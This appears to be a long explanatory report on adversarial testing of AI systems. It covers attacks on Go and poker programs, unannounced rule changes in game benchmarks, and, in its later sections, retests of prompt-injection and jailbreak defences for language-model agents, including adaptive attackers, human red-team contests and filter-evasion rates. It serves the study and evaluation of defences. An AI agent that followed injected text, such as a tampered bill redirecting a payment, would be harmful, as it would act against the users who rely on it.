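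For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already played. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. With less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, using another form of the cyclic attack. To a human, the forms differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

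For the third defence, the team trained a Go program with a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why they misjudged large rings. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the top professionals. The original attacker, without further training, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. A likely remaining cause is self-play itself, or something more general about how deep networks learn.

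The table combines these results with figures from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
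| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with the newest attacks added | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% |
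| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences worked better than the headline figures suggest. A fresh attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, and more training no longer helped it. The undefended program lost nearly every game at 4,096 visits. A tester who reported only one of the two settings could have called the same defence a failure or a success, depending on which one they chose. The gift attack also becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, because it depends on a blind spot only a few moves deep.

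However, the attacker that had trained through all nine rounds won 42 percent of games even at 65,536 visits, with 26 percent of the defender's computing power. It had trained more than the fresh attacker and had practised against every intermediate version of the defender, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any particular attack took relatively little computing power. In the arms race, producing the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. This would favour the defender if there were only a few attacks to find, but an attacker needs only one that works, and training against one kind of ring barely helped KataGo against others. The team thinks that training against enough attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computing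 power. Researchers have since tried similar contests between attackers and defenders on language models.

### KataGo since 2024

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they interact with neighbouring groups, so there are too many combinations for hand-made examples to cover. A large enough ring with the right combination can still fool the network.

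In 2025 *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The test used 24 openings that already contained a ring, each played 30 times against the original cyclic attacker. The mixed network lost 24 percent of these games, while a purely convolutional one lost 70 percent. Both had learned from a million human games instead of self-play, so the comparison isolates the network design well. But nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's own defence had also looked strong until somebody trained a new attacker against it.

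KataGo itself now uses transformers. According to its training log, the first official release to support them came out on July 29, 2026, and they joined the self-play run in late August. They are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, according to the log, but that is no reason to assume they are also safer, because the same attack beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer. That project was much smaller, though, and only a newly trained attacker could settle whether its result applies to the current networks.

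In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, the South Korean newspaper 세계일보 reported. The organisers gave him a two-stone head start and a time advantage because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of the head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he protected his lead to the end.

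Shin narrowly beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Pelrine, a far weaker player, beat an earlier version after giving it nine stones. The versions and settings differed, so the two results don't measure how much advantage the ring attack gives, but no plausible difference between versions explains a gap that large. Pelrine was testing whether KataGo had a weakness he already knew about, while Shin's match tested how well it plays Go.

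### Poker, where the worst case is sometimes known

Go has around 10 to the power of 172 possible positions, too many for anyone to compute a program's worst case exactly, but some forms of poker are small enough to allow it. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, played against itself and recorded how much better each alternative would have done at every decision in the game. It then shifted towards the alternatives that would have improved its results most. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies used during this process approaches a Nash equilibrium.

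The team then calculated the best possible reply to Cepheus. An opponent who played that reply perfectly would win, on average, just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Even after playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, that opponent could not tell the advantage from luck with 95 percent confidence.

Cepheus's result in a fixed-rule environment holds against every opponent, including one who has a copy of the program and unlimited time to study it. KataGo's record offered no such guarantee, because nobody had calculated its worst case. But Cepheus's guarantee covers only the game it solved, and would no longer hold if the game added a third player or allowed larger bets.

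No-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount they have, is vastly larger. For years its best programs solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bet sizes, then used that solution in the real game. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Bowling tested several of them with a method called local best response. At each decision, the tester reads the program's strategy and works out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, given its bets so far. The tester then chooses the action that would win the most if neither player bet again. This is a crude way to play, with almost no planning ahead.

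The tester's method was enough to beat leading programs from the annual computer poker competition by more than three big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only three-quarters of a big blind per hand on average, so these programs lost more than four times as much against the tester as they would have by always folding. Their competition results had not revealed this weakness.

Local best response found no weakness in DeepStack, a newer program from Bowling's group that recomputes its strategy during each hand, and lost money against it. Like any such attack, local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability. It also relies on shortcuts specific to poker, as Wang and colleagues point out, so it can't replace a trained attacker in Go. They and Tseng's team suggest training Go programs with methods designed to approach an equilibrium. One such method has worked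 in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a larger tree of possible games than Go.

### Public play in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five online in April 2019. It won 99.4 percent of its games against more than 3,000 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, for a total of 42 wins, so at least some of them won more than once. That could reflect skill or a strategy that worked repeatedly, and the overall win rate can't be used to determine which. Players had only a few days to look for weaknesses, and the match rules limited both sides to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

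DeepMind tested its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, on the game's public ladder later that year. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. Its opponents had agreed that they might play against an AI but did not know when they were facing one. This kept them from playing unnaturally, but also from studying the program and preparing for it.

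DeepMind did prepare AlphaStar this way. Alongside the main agents, it trained others only to find and exploit the main agents' flaws, so that the main agents would learn to fix them. Both Go teams name this as a possible improvement on plain self-play. Tseng and colleagues used a simpler version in their nine rounds, which helped but did not stop a new attacker.

Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who plays as MaNa, found and exploited a weakness in an earlier version of AlphaStar within a single game, without a copy of the program or any computing power. He had lost five games to AlphaStar in December 2018. In a live rematch in January, he flew a few units into its base and saw its whole army turn back to deal with them. He repeated the raid until he had built an army large enough to win. The rematch used a new version with less training, which had to move a camera around the map as a human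 does, so the raids may not fully explain his win.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, automated the search for moments like that. His method divides a simulated football pitch into 160 areas and tries starting situations with the ball in each. It keeps and modifies those in which TiZero, a strong football program, does worst compared with other programs in the same position. One weakness it found involves the offside rule. The method places the ball and players directly, whereas a real opponent would have to steer the match into those situations.

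## Experiments with changed rules: how game-playing agents cope

A team that knows how a game will change can build its agent to handle that, so a fair test has to keep the change secret. DARPA based its research programme Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) on this principle. Some teams built agents, and a separate team changed the game without telling them how or when. The agents had to cope while playing, without stopping to retrain. Researchers in this field use "novelty" to mean an unannounced change to the game that the agent was not built for.

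One of the games was Monopoly, played on a simulator called GNOME. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how a test runs. The agent plays a series of games, say 40, against three programs with fixed strategies. The first nine follow the normal rules. The change arrives in the tenth and stays until the end, and the agent's builders don't know in advance when it will come. The testers compare the agent's win rate before and after the change, and the agent has to signal when it detects one. The testers keep a library of about 45 to 50 changes, most of them secret. Agents may infer a change only from play, not from traces it leaves in the software, and the testers trust the builders to follow this rule.

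Recolouring a Monopoly property can change the best strategy. Players buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them. Houses raise the rent steeply, but a player can build them only after owning every property in a colour group. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, make up the blue group. If testers turn Boardwalk lime green, a colour no other property has, each of the two becomes a complete group and its owner can build at once. Either property alone is then worth much more, and an agent that still waits to collect both will build too late. But if the testers turn both lime green, the two still form one group and the old strategy works as well as before.

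The effect of a third die is less obvious. A piece moves 10.5 squares per turn on average instead of 7, so it stops on any given square about a third less often per lap. Players still collect $200 per lap, so rent matters less relative to that income. A player on Park Place can no longer reach Boardwalk on the next roll, because it is two squares away and three dice can't total less than three. Kejriwal and Thomas expect colour groups to earn less as a result, while owning all four railroads still pays well.

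The programs that came with the simulator could not adapt to such changes. In one demonstration, every property except Boardwalk and Park Place turned green. When two programs owned one blue property each, both tried to buy the other's and neither would sell. The players collected $200 every lap, so nobody went bankrupt and the game tended to go on forever.

### How the Monopoly agents did

The most detailed results come from an independent evaluator that DARPA paid to test the competing teams. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report these results for their own agent, which did best on most measures. For each possible move, the agent looks one step ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position. The estimate adds up the value of its properties, the rent it expects to gain or lose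 over the next few turns and laps, and its chances of completing a colour group. Rents, prices and dice odds are numbers in the formula that the agent can update, so a new rent affects its next decision.

Each trial lasted 100 games, with one change somewhere along the way. The evaluator sorted the changes by type and difficulty:

| Change to the game | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate | Trials in which the agent correctly detected the change |
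|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 64% | – |
| New kinds of object or action, easy | 71% | 58% | 40% |
| New kinds of object or action, medium | 65% | 62% | 47% |
| New kinds of object or action, hard | 29% | 43% | 48% |
| New values, such as rents, easy | 70% | 62% | 90% |
| New values, medium | 94% | 69% | 90% |
| New values, hard | 62% | 46% | 75% |
| New layout or colour groups, easy | 75% | 58% | 52% |
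| New layout or colour groups, medium | 78% | 51% | 32% |
| New layout or colour groups, hard | 82% | 68% | 32% |

The hard new objects and actions removed nearly all of the agent's advantage, leaving its win rate close to the 25 percent expected of each of four equally good players. Its formula could account for a new rent but had no term for a kind of object that its builders had not imagined. Most other changes hurt it little, and some helped it, probably because its three opponents followed fixed rules and were hurt more.

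The agent won 82 percent of games after hard layout changes, although it detected only a third of the changes. The simulator supplied some of the new values as part of the game's state, so the agent could use them without recognising the change. An opponent who changes the rules to win a real contest has no reason to supply the new values.

Agents that learn by trial and error were more fragile. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), Peng, Balloch and Riedl trained two of them until they won about 48 percent of Monopoly games against a strong rule-based program. When the researchers raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut some rents to zero, the win rate dropped to about 25 percent. Both agents got back to about 50 percent after retraining on the new game, and the one that kept an explicit map of the game's contents recovered faster. But SAIL-ON's rules did not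 allow agents to go offline to retrain. In a separate test, the researchers' system detected 73.8 percent of the changes that an outside team had hidden in the game, with no false alarms.

Peng and colleagues compare these changes to the "house rules" that families add to Monopoly. They say people handle such rules without much trouble, which is plausible, but they did not test any people.

### Language models in unfamiliar positions

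Language models are trained on a large amount of text about chess, so they may play well partly from memory. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate memory from understanding. They collected 500 positions that masters have reached at least 1,000 times each and 500 that arise after ten random moves by each side. They made another 500 by placing the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. The rules of chess are the same in all 1,500 positions.

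Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2 percent of the familiar positions, 8.2 percent of those reached by random moves and 51.6 percent of the scattered ones. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2, 17 and 72 percent. The researchers counted unreadable answers as illegal moves, and these account for almost half of Claude's total. Gemini gave hardly any unreadable answers, so its increase is clearer evidence of a rise in actual illegal moves.

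Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the result is limited evidence about models that think before they move. When the researchers let an older model, GPT-5, reason at moderate length, it made fewer illegal moves in all three sets. Its average loss per move in the scattered positions, with illegal moves counted as a heavy loss, fell by 65 percent but was still equivalent to three pawns. The researchers had no human players for comparison, and the scattered positions may be harder to play well. Difficulty explains the illegal moves less well, because checking whether a bishop may move to a square involves the same procedure in any position.

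### Disguised games and invented games

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, kept the game the same and changed its description. In one disguise, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because, in a grid with the rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, the only sets of three numbers that add up to 15 are the rows, columns and diagonals. A harder version adds 5 to every number, which makes the winning total 30. Another version is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

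The changes barely affected the strongest models. Against a perfect opponent, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a best move every time in every version, GPT-5.4 at least 97 percent of the time and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at least 94 percent. Some smaller models did worse on the river story, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from 96 percent to 70. Yet it chose a best move 99 percent of the time when the winning total was 30, although it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries. It may have recognised the game more often without naming it, but recall alone probably doesn't explain such accurate play.

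The disguised games did take more effort. GPT-5.4 produced more than four times as much text per move for the river story as for ordinary tic-tac-toe, which could matter in a timed contest. How well the models played also depended on the game. In undisguised Connect Four, each of the three strongest models lost all ten of its games against a moderately strong search program.

These findings are compatible with the chess study. Rada and Lisý used high reasoning settings and tiny games, while Pleiss and colleagues used the lowest settings and a game that requires a model to track up to 22 pieces from a line of text. Neither experiment changed the game itself. A disguise also leaves the best strategy intact, so a model that translates the new description correctly can play as before.

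*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new games instead of relying on familiar ones. One of its betting games uses eight cards, the tens to the kings in two suits. Each player gets three cards and can risk a chip to peek at one of the opponent's. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king, so habits from poker can mislead. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 generated games, with the rules available to them.

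In the 27 games the researchers could solve, five leading models broke even on average against a player following the equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips per deal. The models' ranking under the fixed rules of the original 50 games was also a good guide to their ranking under other rules. The rank correlation was 0.96 on ten newly generated games (1 would mean an identical order) and 0.95 on six more, which included a board game, a market and a negotiation.

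Breaking even against an equilibrium player is weaker evidence of how a model would do against an opponent that adapts, since a player who always plays rock also breaks even against the equilibrium mix in rock-paper-scissors. Equilibrium play in these betting games also requires some randomness, but the strongest model gave almost the same answer every time it faced the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models' departures from equilibrium, assuming the models' other moves follow the equilibrium. No opponent in the tournament could have learned to exploit this predictability, because every match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones.

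Another part of the study gave models that kind of knowledge. On five solved games, the researchers scored replies to a programmed opponent from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when it had no information about the opponent's program and around 1 when it could read the program's strategy. A strong language model can evidently exploit an opponent whose plan it can read, so it could also be used as an attacker.

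### ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the rules

Players in all these language-model experiments either knew the rules or could read them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize released on March 25, 2026, gives no rules. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of available inputs, but is not told what the objects are, what the inputs do or how to complete a level. In one game described in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player has to work out that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a reference colour and which should differ. Later levels keep the game's basic mechanics but add new objects or constraints, so the player also has to revise what it has learned.

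According to *VISTA* (2026), a model gets full credit for a level if it matches the number of actions that first-time human players needed, and partial credit if it takes more. This scoring penalises a program that tries everything until something works.

Pleiss and colleagues note that the most capable models of the time scored below 1 percent at the release of ARC-AGI-3. By July, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's memory. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in November, again with those tools. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, the blogger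 Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it decides to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that these two features tripled GPT-5.6's score. A low score can therefore reflect the memory that testers allowed a model as much as its ability to learn rules. A test of how a deployed agent would cope should give it the memory it will actually have.

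ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI could solve the games. It notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

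### Who picks the change

Faster learning makes some hostile rule changes less worthwhile, because the opponent has less time to benefit from the effort of preparing them. In ARC-AGI-3, however, the rules of a level stay the same while the player studies them, the same action always has the same effect, and a failed experiment wastes only a few actions. ARC Prize also made sure that people could solve every game. An opponent would prefer changes that are hard to learn, and could change the rules again once the player had adapted.

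SAIL-ON's testers also spread their changes over a range of types and difficulties instead of looking for the ones that would hurt a particular agent most. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won an average of 70 percent of games across the nine categories of change, seven points less than under the normal rules. An opponent who could pick the category would choose hard new objects and actions, which cut the agent's win rate by 48 points. That figure is an average over several changes, so the worst single change must have lowered the win rate by at least as much.

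Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, came closer to choosing changes for their effect. A program suggested many changes, and a developer picked promising ones, built them into the game and measured their effect on an agent that could not adapt. This took two to four hours per change. The Monopoly agent won 69 percent of its games before the changes. Of twelve changes, two cut its wins by more than 95 percent, eight cut them by between 15 and 50 percent, and two increased them.

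The same method worked on an agent for the shooting game Doom, which had won 99.1 percent of its games. When the player lost one health point every seven turns, the agent won 52.6 percent of its games. When every rotation turned the player an extra 15 degrees to the left, it won none of 1,000 games.

Bercasio and colleagues wanted rule changes with large effects in either direction, because such changes make informative tests. The agent's opponents had no part in choosing them. Someone who wanted the agent to lose could use the same procedure and keep only the harmful changes. A model that learns as quickly as GPT-6.2 Astra might recover from many of those, but none of these experiments let an opponent study such a model and then choose the changes it would face.

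## Retests of AI security defences against attackers who adapt

Security researchers run the kind of experiment that the game studies left out, in which an opponent studies a system and then chooses what it will face. They start with a defence that already has a published score, usually its attack success rate in a static test, which is the share of known attacks on a fixed list that get through. The retest keeps the defence unchanged but replaces the list with an attacker, who tries an input and revises it after each result until it works or the budget runs out. As in the Go experiments, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker didn't search well enough.

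Most recent retests concern language models. The attackers use prompt injections or jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its safety rules.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had the same problem earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many teams published defences that did well against fixed attacks. According to Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) in *AutoDojo*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of these defences in 2018 by adapting the attacks to them, and designers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own work before publishing it. Ma, Li and colleagues also note that in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had been tested this way. Evidently, a defence's success in its designer's own adaptive tests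 was also weak evidence that it was secure.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a classifier on a fixed set of existing attacks gave little protection against new ones. Training that generated new attacks at every step produced real robustness, but only against the kinds of attack it had generated.

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. Others ran general-purpose attack programs with little computing power and didn't adjust them to the defence. Good retests are also harder to run on language models. Against image models, a program that needs little computation finds attacks better than any person can. Programs that attack language models are slow and need a lot of computation, and skilled people often beat them, so a thorough retest needs human attackers as well.

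### Twelve defences and 500 attackers

Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, mainly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences. Most of the original reports gave attack success rates near zero. When the team used the attack it thought most likely to work on each defence, the rate rose above 90 percent for most of the defences.

The twelve used four different ideas:

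- Some reword the prompt, for instance by marking which text the agent should trust. Two of these let through as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. An adaptive attack beat both more than 95 percent of the time.
- Others train the model on examples of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the retest reached 96 percent.
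- Four put a separate filter in front of the model to catch suspicious text. Three fell more than 90 percent of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, held out somewhat better, at 71 percent.
- Two rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The attackers got past both.

In the AgentDojo tests, one language model wrote candidate texts and another judged how close each came to succeeding. The next attempt started from the best candidates. The program could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario.

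The same tests also show that a perfect score against a fixed list of attacks can mean little. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, let through none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 75 percent of the adaptive ones. A defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly on the fixed list if it had been added to GPT-5 Mini.

Some defences helped GPT-5 Mini against the adaptive attack. Spotlighting, a prompt-rewording method, cut the attack's success rate from 75 percent to 47, and PIGuard cut it to 49. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would push these rates back up, but they did not test this. Spotlighting made almost no difference to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time with it and 100 percent without it. PIGuard helped Gemini, but the agent then completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74.

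The human attackers competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the humans because it pools everyone who tried. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

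The search program tailored its text to each scenario separately, so its results don't show whether an attack that works on one task would work on another. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an earlier test of this question, run with the UK AI Security Institute on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A recent upgrade had made the model much harder to hijack with known attacks. The testers developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, although they had been designed only for office tasks.

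Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81 percent is no guide to current models. The held-back tasks are the valuable part of the design because they show that the attackers had not merely found quirks in a few tasks.

### An attacker who sees only successes

Nasr and colleagues gave their search program a lot of help, including the filters' own confidence scores, while Ma and colleagues gave their attacker very little. This attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses, if any, and can't see the agent's reasoning or actions. It plants one text, which has to work across different users' requests, and learns only how many times the text succeeded. A language model then revises the text, and the process runs for six rounds.

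The team tested ten defences on five models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, an older and easily fooled OpenAI model, on 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The last column shows how often the agent completed the user's task without an attack.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% | 52% | 67% |
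| PIGuard | Filters text | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7% | 15% | 47% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 3% | 6% | 49% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| ROPE | Restricts actions | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| CaMeL | Restricts actions | 0% | 0% | 26% |

In a few rows the fixed attack did better than the adaptive one, because the researchers made the adaptive attacker submit newly written text even when an old attack worked better. A real attacker would use whichever was stronger, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk. The team ran each test once and warns against drawing conclusions from small differences.

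The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0 to 28 percent, the largest rise in the study, but the size of the rise depended heavily on the model behind the filter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose only to 4.6 percent, and with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.8 percent. Claude Haiku hardly needed the filter, since even with no defence only 0.3 percent of the fixed attacks and 1.8 percent of the adaptive ones succeeded. It therefore did almost as well against this adaptive attacker as it had in the fixed test.

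Attacks also succeeded more often when users told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. On GPT-4o mini with the PIGuard filter, 54 percent of attacks succeeded in those cases, compared with 17 percent when users spelled out exactly what they wanted. The 54 percent figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with other filters and models.

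### Restricting actions instead of recognising text

The four defences at the bottom of the table limit what the agent can do after reading malicious text, rather than trying to spot the text. CaMeL, which goes furthest, uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails, web pages and other outside material, but cannot act. Before each action, the system checks the source of every piece of information the action uses. ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as a payee's account number, came from outside material instead of from the user. Progent and DRIFT work out from the user's request which actions the task should need, and limit the agent to those.

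Suppose someone asks an agent to pay the electricity bill, and a thief has tampered with the bill. If a filter checks whether the text looks like an attack, the thief can keep rewording it until it looks like an ordinary bill. A rule that account numbers must come from the user restricts the agent's actions instead. It blocks the payment to the thief however the bill is worded, because the account number still came from the bill.

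The DRIFT defence mixes the two approaches. Part of it is a language model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, which again relies on recognising bad text. The adaptive attacker more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o mini, although the rate stayed low.

But the honest electricity company's account number is also on the bill, so a strict rule blocks the legitimate payment along with the theft, unless the user types in the number or approves an exception. These defences work best when the user can say in advance what should happen, and people often use agents to avoid having to do that. CaMeL let through almost no attacks on any of the five models, but it cut the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed from 67 percent to 26 percent.

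A defence can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes only slightly. On AgentDojo, ROPE and Progent each reduced it by at most about seven percentage points with three of the five models, though ROPE reduced it by almost 16 with one of the others. But the reduction may be different on another set of tasks. On AgentDyn, a collection of more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o mini completed 47 percent without a defence, 43 percent with ROPE and only 7 percent with Progent. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing detailed policies for every set of tools. They note that when another team tried it there, no attack succeeded but the agent completed none of its users' tasks, the same result an agent that does nothing would get.

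Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their retest. With these defences, the agent fixes its plan before reading the attacker's text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They also consider such defences suitable for only a limited range of tasks. The defences they broke therefore all depend on a model to recognise or resist bad text. Restrictions depend on someone having written the right policy, and a rule about actions does not stop an agent from repeating a false claim in its answer.

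### A public contest against thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with human attackers. The security company Gray Swan ran it as a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of late 2025, which acted as office assistants, programmers or operators of a computer screen. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

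Participants attacked successfully 8,648 times and beat every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's rate stayed roughly constant over thousands of attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

All the successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 came in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, whereas attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5 percent chance, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of success, but the risk was much less evenly spread. For a company choosing a model, the number of scenarios that attackers could break at all may be more useful than the rate per attempt.

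Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would have to find this out. However, the rates are averages that include beginners, and a small number of skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than the average. The organisers had also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have made them easier or harder to fool.

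After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports this asymmetry, and also that more capable models were not consistently more secure. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, recommends such contests particularly for models that already resist known fixed attacks.

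### New attacks and adaptive attacks

A retest can raise the attack success rate just because its attacks are new to the defence, even if nobody adapted them to it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, published in November, let us separate the effect of novelty from that of adaptation. They tested agents that browse the web for a user and meet a pop-up whose harmful purpose is not visible on the screen. One kind of agent sees only a picture of the page, and the other also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the page.

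The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average against both kinds of agent. But a fixed set of pop-ups, written without any particular defence in mind, succeeded against undefended agents 89 to 92 percent of the time, and most of the defences made little or no difference. Several of the same defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older collection, where the pop-ups stated their harmful purpose openly. For most defences, a new fixed set of pop-ups was therefore enough to expose the weakness, and adapting the attacks raised the success rate by only a few percentage points.

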